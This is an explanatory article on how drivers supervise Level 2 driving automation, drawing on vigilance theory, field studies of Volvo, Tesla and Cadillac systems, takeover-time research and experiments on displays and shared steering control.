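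Rarity gives people a good reason to raise the threshold. If a proportion p of events are real signals, the costs of errors are lowest when a person responds only to evidence that is at least

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a real signal as from a harmless event. When signals and harmless events are equally common and both errors cost the same, this comes to 1. When only 1 percent of events are signals, it rises to 99. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would then minimize errors by letting about 90 percent of the signals go by. In experiments, people do raise their thresholds when signals become rarer, though usually by less than this formula recommends.

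If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the difference cancels out the effect of rarity, and the formula comes back to 1 even when only 1 percent of events are signals. A crash is usually far worse than a needless tap on the brakes, so drivers should keep a much lower threshold than rarity alone would suggest. But people do not seem to adjust easily. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues traced the extra misses in their search task to a stricter threshold, with no loss of sensitivity. Several attempts to get the searchers to lower it failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked.

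In the fog experiment, drivers' hits and false alarms both fell during the drive, so they were becoming less ready to respond. Their sensitivity also fell. The researchers acknowledge that they may have caused some of the change in threshold, because 10 percent of the waiting cars were dangerous in the practice drive and only about 5 percent in the real one. That would not explain the loss of sensitivity. *Vigilance and Sustained Attention* cites a 1979 finding by Parasuraman that sensitivity declines only when events come quickly and the task burdens memory. If so, drivers on a quiet freeway may suffer mainly from the stricter threshold.

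*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a recent simulator study, tested drivers by day and after dark. Darkness affected when drivers first noticed a hazard, but not how they responded. Automation did affect the response. Most drivers acted early when driving manually, and tended to wait and react when supervising. Some of the supervisors may have seen the hazard and given the car a chance to deal with it. If so, they needed stronger grounds for taking over, which a camera that tracks the driver's eyes would not detect.

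The search experiments probably understate the problem in one respect, because even a 1 percent target rate is much higher than the rate of critical failures on the road. They may overstate it in another, because a searcher has to decide about each image and move on, while a driver approaching a stopped truck may have several seconds in which it becomes easier to see.

### When looking away is reasonable

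In the research discussed so far, a missed failure counts as the person's shortcoming. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, specialists in how people supervise machines, objected to this in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design." Calling an operator complacent requires knowing how often they should have checked the machine. A missed signal is not enough evidence, because an operator with several things to monitor can follow the best possible schedule and still be looking elsewhere when the signal appears. For example, if a gauge shows each failure for ten seconds and the operator looks at it every 20 seconds, the operator will miss half of the failures. Whether that is too many depends on how serious the failures are and what else needed attention.

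The same reasoning applies to a driver. Watching the road pays only if the crash losses it prevents per hour are worth more than the driver's attention. Suppose that an hour of attention is worth $12 to the driver, that a crash costs $100,000 on average, and that a watching driver prevents every crash. The break-even failure rate is then

$12 ÷ $100,000 = 0.00012 per hour

or one critical failure in about 8,300 hours. At 60 mph that is about 500,000 miles. If failures are rarer than this, watching costs more than it saves.

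Current systems may be far from that point. The automation in the earlier examples, with one critical failure per 1,000 miles, would fail about every 17 hours at 60 mph. Watching it would prevent $6,000 in losses per hour, far more than the $12 that an hour of the driver's free time is worth. The break-even point also depends heavily on the assumed cost of a crash. If the average critical failure led to a loss of $10 million, as it might on a road where many failures would kill someone, watching would be worthwhile until failures were rarer than one in about 830,000 hours.

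The best schedule for checking a machine can be all or nothing. Suppose each glance takes the same effort, and a failure stays visible for ten seconds. A glance every ten seconds then catches every failure. Each of those glances prevents the same expected loss, so either all of them are worth the effort or none of them are. As failures become rarer, the best schedule therefore stays the same until the glances are no longer worth the effort, and then it is best not to look at all. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best schedule for a simulated flight task like Parasuraman's, and also finds that it should be the same whatever the automation's reliability.

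That article then applies the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others, but they improved over time. This improvement does not fit with complacency, which should get worse as trust builds, but it does not show that they had been dividing their attention wisely either. In the 1992 experiment, the people with changeable automation caught many more failures and did no worse on the joystick and fuel tasks. The extra checking apparently took little away from those tasks, so it is hard to defend the constant group's neglect of the gauges as a sensible use of attention.

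Drivers are in a much worse position to make this trade-off, because they do not know the failure rate and cannot learn it from their own driving. The table compares three cars, using the same $100,000 loss.

| Critical failures | Losses that watching prevents, per hour | Chance of 100 hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One in 830 hours | $120 | 89% |
| One in 8,300 hours | $12 | 98.8% |
| One in 83,000 hours | $1.20 | 99.9% |

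The benefit of watching is ten times the burden for the first car and a tenth of it for the third, but either car is likely to go a hundred hours without a failure. A driver who starts out thinking that their car is equally likely to be the first or the third should still, after those hundred hours, put the chance that it is the first at 47 percent. To be 95 percent confident that failures are rarer than one in 8,300 hours, the driver would need about 25,000 hours without any, which would take 68 years at an hour a day. Drivers can learn something from smaller mistakes, such as a late lane change, but a car that drives smoothly in ordinary traffic can still fail to recognize an overturned truck.

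People draw confident conclusions from much less than a hundred hours of experience. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015, when a maintenance team walked back along a line while trains were running. The team had done the same earlier that day without trouble and assumed it would be fine again after lunch. The same article recommends safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones's distinction between people who do not see a risk and people who see it and accept it. Better information about failure rates would help a driver who doesn't see the risk, but it could make a driver who accepts the risk more comfortable looking away.

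Even a driver who knew the exact failure rate might look away too soon, because insurers, passengers and people in other cars bear part of the loss. Suppose that not having to watch the road is worth $12 an hour to the driver, and that a missed failure causes a $100,000 crash, of which the driver bears $30,000. The driver then gains by looking away if failures are rarer than one in 2,500 hours. If the car fails once in 5,000 hours, looking away has an expected cost of $6 an hour to the driver and $14 to everyone else, so the total cost exceeds the $12 benefit.

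## How drivers' attention changes over weeks of real use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two. To see what people do over weeks, researchers have put cameras in cars and recorded volunteers on their ordinary trips. The volunteers mostly did more eating, grooming and phone handling with the automation on than when driving manually, at least after some practice. It is less clear how quickly that habit forms and how it affects the miss probability, m.

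### Volvo drivers over four weeks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent ten people a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which adds continuous lane centering. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) compared both with manual driving. Here, "disengagement" means handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel, not switching the automation off. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to disengage. With adaptive cruise control alone, they disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less.

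That contrast suggests that automated steering affects drivers' attention more than automated speed control does. But IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that only four of the ten drivers still used cruise control by itself once they knew both systems, and that those four seldom did.

IIHS has revised the trial's best-known number. It first announced that practiced Pilot Assist users were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. After the researchers found errors in their video coding and recoded all the footage, IIHS changed the figure to 17. In the correction, IIHS presented 17 as a comparison with the start of the trial. But in a later analysis of the same group, 17 is the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving, and the increase over the first two weeks is about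 tenfold.

The later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), covers 29 drivers who borrowed the two Volvos between November 2016 and May 2019. Group A is the original ten. Group B drove after a software update that kept the automated steering on through more stretches of road, and group C after a second update that made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. Analysts reviewed video of freeway driving above 25 mph and marked when a driver was using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for something. The table gives the percentage of driving time spent on these activities.

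| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted with it by the end. This is consistent with people growing complacent as they come to trust a system. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning and hardly changed.

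The results for groups A and B need caution because they come from very little driving, as the last column shows. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined 0.6 hours, so their 24.7 percent comes to about nine minutes of distraction. Group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of one hour, or just under four minutes. A single long episode could change such figures a good deal, so the statistical uncertainty is wide. The tenfold increase in group A's odds of driving with no hands could be anything from about threefold to 33-fold. Group C did more than 80 percent of all the Pilot Assist driving, so its results are the most reliable, and they show no increase over the month.

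Drivers' attention may change with hours of use rather than with weeks. In the first two weeks, the average driver in group A used Pilot Assist for about ten minutes on the roads in the analysis, and the average driver in group C used it for two hours. Group C may have gone through the same change in its first few days. In the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) lean toward a similar explanation, that people who drive a lot where the system works well may adapt sooner.

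For Group C, the researchers also began favoring recruits with high highway mileage and emphasized the automation's benefits in training, whereas earlier sessions had emphasized its limits. The data cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of the software updates.

In *Exploring Driver Adaptation to L2 System Features*, Klauer and Fincannon of Virginia Tech studied 82 people who borrowed Level 2 cars for four weeks. They divided the driving into the first three hours of use, the next five, and everything after that. The data appear to come from a study that, according to NHTSA, had finished collecting data by December 2017. As drivers gained experience, they did more of the side tasks known to be risky in ordinary cars, but only while the automation was on. The researchers also followed a separate group of 33 people for a year in their own cars. In this group, too, risky side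 tasks were more common with the automation on than off.

The borrowers also switched the automation on at higher speeds after the first three hours, and then those speeds leveled off. Traffic may explain some of the difference between driving with and without automation, since people tend to switch it on when the road is clear.

### Learning what the car will tolerate

The Volvo study recorded how distracted people were. A study of Tesla drivers looked more closely at how they fitted other activities around the car's safeguards against distraction.

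In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people for a month as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before. At that time, Autopilot monitored attention only by checking whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a small icon, a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, and eventually slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The researchers coded the drivers' hands, gaze and activities frame by frame, from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it.

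The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, alerts that stopped at the silent first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers were relying on the reminders more often and responding before they became a nuisance.

Around first-stage alerts, drivers spent 33 percentage points more of the time with no hands on the wheel by the fourth week than in the first. Time looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did time on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers who let go of the wheel again after an alert ended did so about a second sooner. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the group's president, David Harkey, says that people taught to treat nudging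 the wheel as paying attention will treat it that way.

The alerts also did not reliably identify inattentive drivers. In about half of the first-stage alerts, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor. Some drivers responded to alerts by using a knee to turn the wheel. Because the message appeared on the central display, it also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time before a first-stage alert and 56 percent of the time during it. These alerts lasted about three seconds on average.

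Four drivers let the warning sequence run to a lockout. One had 12 lockouts, and the other three had four in total. Thirteen of the 16 lockouts came in the first two weeks, so even the driver with 12 seems to have learned from them. A monthly average over all 14 drivers obscures this kind of driver, who may account for much of the risk.

Mueller and colleagues coded only the parts of each trip around the alerts, so they cannot say whether drivers became less attentive overall or only at those times. They also did not compare Autopilot with manual driving. In about a third of the first-stage alerts, they could not tell where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

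### What people are told beforehand

If training made group C more relaxed, the effect should show up when researchers deliberately vary the training. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) did this with 96 drivers at Virginia Tech in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They modified an Infiniti Q50 so that its automated steering could work well or less well, and told drivers in training that it was more or less capable. For some drivers, this description was wrong. Each person drove on public roads and then on a test track, in a single session of about four hours.

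On public roads, drivers whose training had led them to expect a capable system were more likely to have their hands off the wheel, whether or not the car was capable. First-time users apparently relied on what they had heard as much as on how the car behaved, which makes it more plausible that training contributed to group C's distraction.

On the track, the researchers had drivers text, watch a video or simply drive, and halfway through staged an emergency in which the car either began to leave its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view. The training changed what drivers did with their hands, but neither it nor the quality of the steering measurably affected how fast they responded. The test was coarse because each driver faced only one staged emergency, and drivers on a test track may half expect something to happen. Still, the result is a reason not to treat hands-off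 time as a substitute for measuring how drivers respond to a failure.

The emergency led drivers in every condition to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, but their stated trust in the system did not drop significantly. Most people would not experience such an emergency in four weeks of ordinary driving.

### The case that drivers stay vigilant

The best-known contrary result comes from a study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) covers Tesla drivers who used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of their miles. The researchers reviewed 18,928 times when Autopilot was switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", in which the traffic or the road posed some challenge. For each, several people had to agree on whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. They judged that the driver had done so in every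 case, which the researchers called "functional vigilance".

According to a summary by Rei, in *MIT Study*, drivers acted before the situation developed in 90.6 percent of cases and responded promptly in another 4.5 percent, with the remainder classed as "other". Drivers, then, often recognized a place or traffic pattern that Autopilot might not handle and took over early. Measures of where drivers look and put their hands do not capture this skill. The result fits Koopman's expectation that drivers learn a system's familiar weaknesses.

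About 390 of the cases were prompt responses. If those were a fair sample of critical failures, the absence of misses among them would put m, the miss rate, below about 0.8 percent with 95 percent confidence.

The researchers started from occasions when Autopilot was switched off, so their cases are not a fair sample of the problems that arose. Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* reports that the car initiated 0.5 percent of these. In nearly all the others, the driver had decided to take over, usually after noticing something. Suppose Autopilot made 1,000 dangerous errors and drivers overlooked 50 of them, escaping each time because another car happened to move out of the way. The researchers would have reviewed only the 950 errors to which a driver responded. Late takeovers would still have shown up, so the study is some evidence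 that drivers who noticed a problem did not usually notice it at the last moment, but it provides very little evidence about problems they never noticed.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* raises other objections. The researchers recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, which attract many enthusiasts and shareholders who may drive carefully in a study of a product they want to succeed. Participants who borrowed a car had passed a check of their driving record and got more training than an ordinary buyer. The data contained no crashes, and the study had not been peer reviewed. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article, discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but this does not affect the objections about sampling.

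Fridman and colleagues made several of these points themselves, noting that their drivers were tech-savvy and included no teenagers, and that problems might emerge over longer periods. They also suggested that Autopilot's frequent imperfections in those years may have helped keep drivers alert. If so, the finding would not apply to a smoother system.

A 2021 MIT analysis was less reassuring than the earlier MIT result. It modeled glances around 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off. InsideEVs reports that drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on and made fewer driving-related glances. According to Electrek, the underlying recordings cover nearly 500,000 miles driven by Model S and Model X owners. The two MIT results are compatible, because a driver can look away more often and still take over in time at every exit ramp they know to be difficult.

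### Hands-free cars and city streets

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cars that required hands on the wheel, and the Volvo data stop in 2019. Hands-free highway systems have since become common. Ford's *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (2026) reports 1.22 million vehicles with its system alone. In such cars, hands-off time is not a sign of inattention, so researchers have to measure gaze instead. NHTSA has commissioned a field study of current systems that uses cameras to track drivers' eyes, but the agency's status report describes equipment and recruitment and gives no results.

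The largest recent collection, from Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), covers both city streets and freeways. It contains 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, recorded with openpilot, a driver-assistance program that also logs data. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. Treating the switch-off as the moment of response therefore makes drivers look slower than they were. The clips show the road ahead but not the driver's face, and they share a limitation with the 2019 MIT data because every clip is centered on a takeover.

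There is even less public evidence on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also steers through cities. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had used it for at least six months. Interviews can show why people trust a system, but not where they were looking while using it.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) covers a congressman's request that NHTSA say whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* describes similar cases that Canadian police caught during 2026. These cases show that some drivers sleep with the system on, but a rate can't be calculated without knowing how many hours of driving the 43 videos came from.

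### From distracted time to missed failures

The cameras measure how often the driver would be busy with something else when a failure occurred, but m also depends on what the driver does next. A driver who is distracted for a third of the time, like those in group C, would therefore not necessarily miss a third of critical failures.

In the formula from earlier, m = a·m1 + (1 − a)·m2, the recordings help estimate only a, the share of critical failures that occur while the driver is attentive. The same recordings are therefore consistent with very different values of m. If m1, the miss probability for an attentive driver, stays at 1 percent, m is 34 percent when a distracted driver misses every failure and about 2 percent when a distracted driver misses 5 percent of them.

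Even the value of a is uncertain, because the categories analysts can see on video are only rough signs of attention. Almost all of group B's distraction in weeks 3 and 4 was eating, grooming and similar activities, and a person can eat while watching the road. A driver can also have both hands on the wheel and eyes ahead but be thinking about something else. As the earlier example of easy and hard stretches showed, a depends on where the distraction occurs as well as how much there is.

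The length of each lapse matters as well as the total. Suppose two drivers both look away 20 percent of the time, one for 2 seconds in every 10 and the other for 12 seconds in every 60. A critical failure leaves 6 seconds to prevent a crash, and each driver needs 2 of those seconds after looking up. The driver with short glances away always looks up in time. The driver with long ones is too late if the failure starts during the first 8 seconds of a glance, which happens 13 percent of the time. If the failure leaves only 3 seconds, the first driver is too late 10 percent of the time and the second 18 percent.

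This makes the Tesla results hard to interpret. More frequent but shorter lapses could lower m for failures that develop slowly and raise it for sudden ones. IIHS says the safety effect is hard to measure and that lapses can become so frequent that the attentive moments between them are of little use. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses a more suitable measure, the length of single glances into the cabin. In data from more than 100 Mercedes test vehicles, recorded in 2022 and 2023, glance length varied with speed and with whether lane centering was on. However, many of the drivers were company employees, and glance length still has to be compared with how quickly failures develop.

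Risk figures from manual driving cannot be applied directly to Level 2 driving. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) repeats the well-known estimate that looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. In a manually driven car, nobody is steering properly during those two seconds, but Level 2 automation keeps steering, so the glance does harm only if it coincides with a critical failure. For this reason, Klauer and Fincannon warn that their study was not a risk analysis. Reagan and colleagues say that a given distraction ought to be safer with the automation on, other things being equal, but that nobody has demonstrated this and that people may offset the benefit by being distracted more. IIHS (2024) finds little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents collisions, which is consistent with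 such an offset but does not establish it.

Measuring m directly would require counting critical failures, including the ones drivers missed, and the camera studies are far too small for that. At the illustrative rate of one critical failure per 1,000 miles, the 29 Volvo drivers would have met about two with Pilot Assist on, and the 14 Tesla drivers about 12. The Tesla drivers would probably have caught all 12 if m were 1 percent, but there would also be more than a one-in-four chance of that if m were 10 percent.

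## Why a watching driver can still fail to prevent a crash

A driver who is looking at the road when the automation fails must still see the hazard, realize that the car will not deal with it, decide whether to brake or steer, get hands and feet to the controls, and control the car well enough to avoid a crash. People driving manually go through the same steps, except that they never have to wonder whether the car will act first. In the best-known experiment on attentive supervisors, most of the failures occurred at that extra step.

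### Expecting the car to brake

Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars published the experiment in 2018. Seventy-six Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automation, each supervised a self-steering car for 30 minutes on a rural test track in Sweden. The car followed another Volvo at up to 43 mph and drove almost flawlessly. Then the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The drivers could have glimpsed the object about 11 seconds before reaching it, as they came over a crest, but the lead car then blocked their view until the object was about 60 meters, or 3 seconds, away. The test car did not brake or give any warning.

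The researchers had told all the drivers to supervise the car and intervene when needed. Sixty had also attended a half-hour class, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and included a video of it failing to detect one. Every driver got a reminder after looking away too long, and 30 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object. Given the size of the sample, the true share for such drivers could be between about 19 and 39 percent. Requiring hands on the wheel did not help. Among the 60 drivers who took the class, 9 of the 30 with the requirement crashed, as did 7 of the 30 without it. Most of those nine had their hands on the wheel as they approached the object.

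Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the video again and timed each step of the drivers' responses. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Drivers showed surprise sooner at the inflatable car than at the garbage bag, but they began steering at about the same time for both. Afterward, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act.

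Victor's team concluded that these drivers saw the object but wrongly predicted how the car would respond. They compare this to two badminton partners who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. One driver was about to steer around the bag but held off, thinking the car would do it. Half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced the drivers more than the class did. Training made no measurable difference to response times in the Virginia Tech test-track study either.

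Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, but they rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag may cite trust to explain why they did nothing. Six of the 16 people who crashed after taking the class had also glanced away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the object. Excluding drivers who glanced away in those seconds, at least 22 percent still crashed.

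The drivers may have been more passive than they would be on a highway, because there was no other traffic, a safety driver sat in the back, and the objects were soft. Two of the drivers who hit the bag said they chose not to intervene. On the other hand, the drivers had only 30 minutes to get used to a car that worked, whereas an owner may have had months.

### Two and a half seconds

Suppose a car traveling at 70 mph, or about 31 meters per second, approaches a stopped car in its lane, as happened in two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Hard braking at 7 meters per second squared would stop it in

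speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 31.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 70 meters

If the driver can first see the stopped car from 150 meters away, that leaves 80 meters, or about 2.6 seconds, to notice it, doubt the automation and press the brake.

A driver who expects the car to brake has little time to doubt that it will, because there is no evidence of a failure until braking is overdue. Suppose the automation normally brakes for a stopped car at 4 meters per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

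| Event | Distance to the stopped car | Time since it came into view |
|---|---|---|
| The stopped car comes into view | 150 m | 0 s |
| The automation should start braking | 122 m | 0.9 s |
| Last chance for the driver to brake hard and stop in time | 70 m | 2.6 s |
| Impact, if nobody brakes | 0 m | 4.8 s |

A driver who waits for the automation to start braking has only 1.7 seconds left if it doesn't. A driver who starts braking one second too late hits the stopped car at about 47 mph. Steering around the car takes less distance than braking, but the next lane must be free and the driver must know that it is.

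The result depends heavily on when the stopped car comes into view. On a straight, empty freeway, a driver may see it from well beyond 150 meters. If a vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals it at 60 meters, as in the Volvo experiment, no driver traveling at 70 mph could stop in time.

### How long people take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. They define takeover time as the time from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions. For Level 2 automation it was 2.14 seconds, which would fit within the 2.6 seconds in the example.

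An average takeover time that fits within the time available does not mean that most crashes would be avoided. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, stresses that takeover times have a long tail of slow drivers, for whom a time limit based on the average would be too short. Suppose individual times average 2.14 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, similar to the spread in several of the studies reviewed. With a typical long-tailed (lognormal) distribution, about a quarter of drivers would need more than 2.6 seconds. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a set of lecture slides by two members of the 2019 team, makes a similar point, describing collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

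Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what slows drivers down.

| Comparison | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| With a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s longer |
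| Other traffic nearby (few studies) | 0.49 s longer |
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 s longer |

The last comparison shows that drivers partly choose how long they take to take over, since those given more time use some of it. Drivers facing an emergency may therefore be faster than the overall average suggests. The second comparison suggests that experiments that stage one failure after another may make drivers look faster than they would be on the road. A driver whose car has a critical failure every 1,000 miles will have lost most of the benefit of practice by the next one.

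The 0.58-second saving probably understates the value of a request. Drivers who hit the object without touching the controls have no takeover time, so the comparison would exclude them.

### When the car asks for help

*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) describes almost the same emergency with the inflatable car, but this time most of the drivers got a request to take over. Thirty-three of them had been riding in what they believed was a fully automated car and were free to read or use a phone. Seventeen got the request 9 seconds before they would reach the object, and the other 16 got it 18 seconds before. They had to press two buttons to switch the automation off, and then a voice told them to drive the car. All 33 avoided the object.

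A comparison group of 15 people who steered for themselves with adaptive cruise control on, and got no request, also all avoided the object. If they had been as likely to crash as the supervisors in the 2018 experiment, the chance of all 15 avoiding it would have been less than 1 percent. Avoiding the object was apparently not hard for people who knew it was their job, even without a warning. That fits the explanation based on expectation, although these were different people tested at a different time. Only 33 drivers were in the groups that got a request, so the true crash rate for such drivers could still be as high as 9 percent.

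The people with magazines did better than those who had been watching the road, but the car had asked them to take over, and it can do that only if it recognizes the problem in time. Researchers recommend takeover time limits ranging from 5 to 15 seconds for Level 3 cars, according to Liang and colleagues. To give even 5 seconds at 70 mph, a car would have to detect the obstacle from at least 157 meters away. In a silent failure, the car does not detect the obstacle or does not recognize it as a threat.

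There is some evidence from real roads on how drivers respond when a Level 2 system disengages. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, lent 14 people a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free highway system, for a month each. Over 5,514 miles, the system initiated 265 disengagements, about one every 21 miles. They analyzed the 187 that had clear video and followed at least ten seconds of Super Cruise use.

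Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds on average to start steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for drivers with at least one hand on it. The share of glances at the road fell from 83 percent in the five seconds before a disengagement to 68 percent in the five seconds after, while the share at the instrument display rose from 8 to 27 percent. Drivers seem to have been looking for an explanation, and in an emergency that search would use up time they needed to respond to the hazard.

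These figures don't measure how well people handle critical failures. Super Cruise announced each disengagement, so drivers didn't have to notice it on their own, and the system kept centering the car in its lane until the driver steered. In 89 percent of cases, cruise control also stayed on. Most of the disengagements happened in daylight on dry roads, and many may have posed no danger.

A hand on the wheel has a 0.6-second advantage because it lets a driver steer sooner after deciding to. Hands on the wheel made no difference in the 2018 experiment because the drivers who crashed on the test track mostly decided too late or not at all.

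### Controlling the car after taking over

A driver can also take over in time but handle the car badly. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2013 simulator study in which drivers had 5 or 7 seconds to respond to a hazard. Some left their lane or steered late, and accelerations were two to three times as strong as with manual drivers. Much of this may come from being rushed. Drivers who have been reading must first look up and grasp the wheel, so they start the maneuver later and make it more abruptly. In the 2022 test-track study, drivers had time to do this before the obstacle appeared, and they avoided it about as well as people who had been steering all along.

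Sleepiness can affect this step too. In an earlier part of Victor's research, in which the car braked by itself, one driver slept through the emergency and then pressed the accelerator when asked to brake.

The skill decay that concerned Bainbridge involves months of disuse, so a 30-minute drive cannot show whether it happens. Most Level 2 owners still drive by hand at times, which should preserve ordinary steering and braking skills. They may get less practice at anticipating how traffic ahead will develop, and drivers rarely made hard emergency maneuvers even before automation.

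### Showing drivers what the car is about to do

If drivers crash because they misjudge what the automation will do, showing them its plans might help. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator. One group saw boxes projected onto the view ahead, around the objects the car had detected. A second saw the car's planned path as a green line, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver went through six situations in which the automation failed without warning, such as when a pedestrian crossed against a red light. When the car failed to detect a pedestrian, the box would be missing or the green line would run straight through the person.

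Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analyzed, or about 15 percent. They were much less likely to succeed at night or when the hazard was initially hidden, such as behind a parked car. Such failures occur at the first step, seeing the hazard, and can happen even when the driver is paying attention.

None of the displays had a statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. But there was an indirect effect, in that drivers with the displays rated their own awareness of the situation higher, and those who rated it higher took over more often. For the boxes, the estimated indirect effect was 0.43 on the model's scale, with practically no direct effect. For the planned path, an indirect effect of 0.33 was offset by a direct effect of −0.34. That direct effect could easily be chance, but there is no evidence that showing the path helped overall.

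Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew the outcome. Someone who has just missed a pedestrian will probably report having been less aware, so the link between awareness and success may partly reflect the outcome's effect on the ratings. With 12 drivers per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

The effect on trust is more worrying. Drivers who saw the planned path, with or without the boxes, trusted the system significantly more than those with no display, while ratings of awareness were highest with the boxes. If high trust contributed to the crashes in the Volvo experiment, a display that raises trust without clearly improving takeovers could do harm. A missing box is also easy to overlook, especially for a driver who relies on the boxes to find hazards.

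### Steering together or taking turns

Another approach is to keep the driver steering all the time. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, and the car follows the combined force. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time, and a firm enough push by the driver switches off the automation's steering. With shared control, a driver can make small steering corrections without deciding to take over.

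*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of control in a simulator with 24 drivers, each of whom did four drives with each kind. The car traveled at 50 km/h (31 mph) and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. Once in every automated drive, it silently steered toward a motorcyclist.

With shared control, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner, a very large difference. The shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was 0.35 standard deviations longer, and the strongest force drivers applied to the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations lower. Drivers also intervened more often. Measures of smoothness, such as sudden changes in acceleration, did not clearly differ.

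The safety margin improved much less than reaction time did, and part of the improvement in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. With shared control, they counted a reaction when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's, whereas with traded control they counted it when control passed to the driver. Small corrections could therefore register sooner under shared control.

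When the automation is wrong, shared control keeps steering toward the hazard while the driver steers away. Some drivers complained that the wheel forced them into certain moves.

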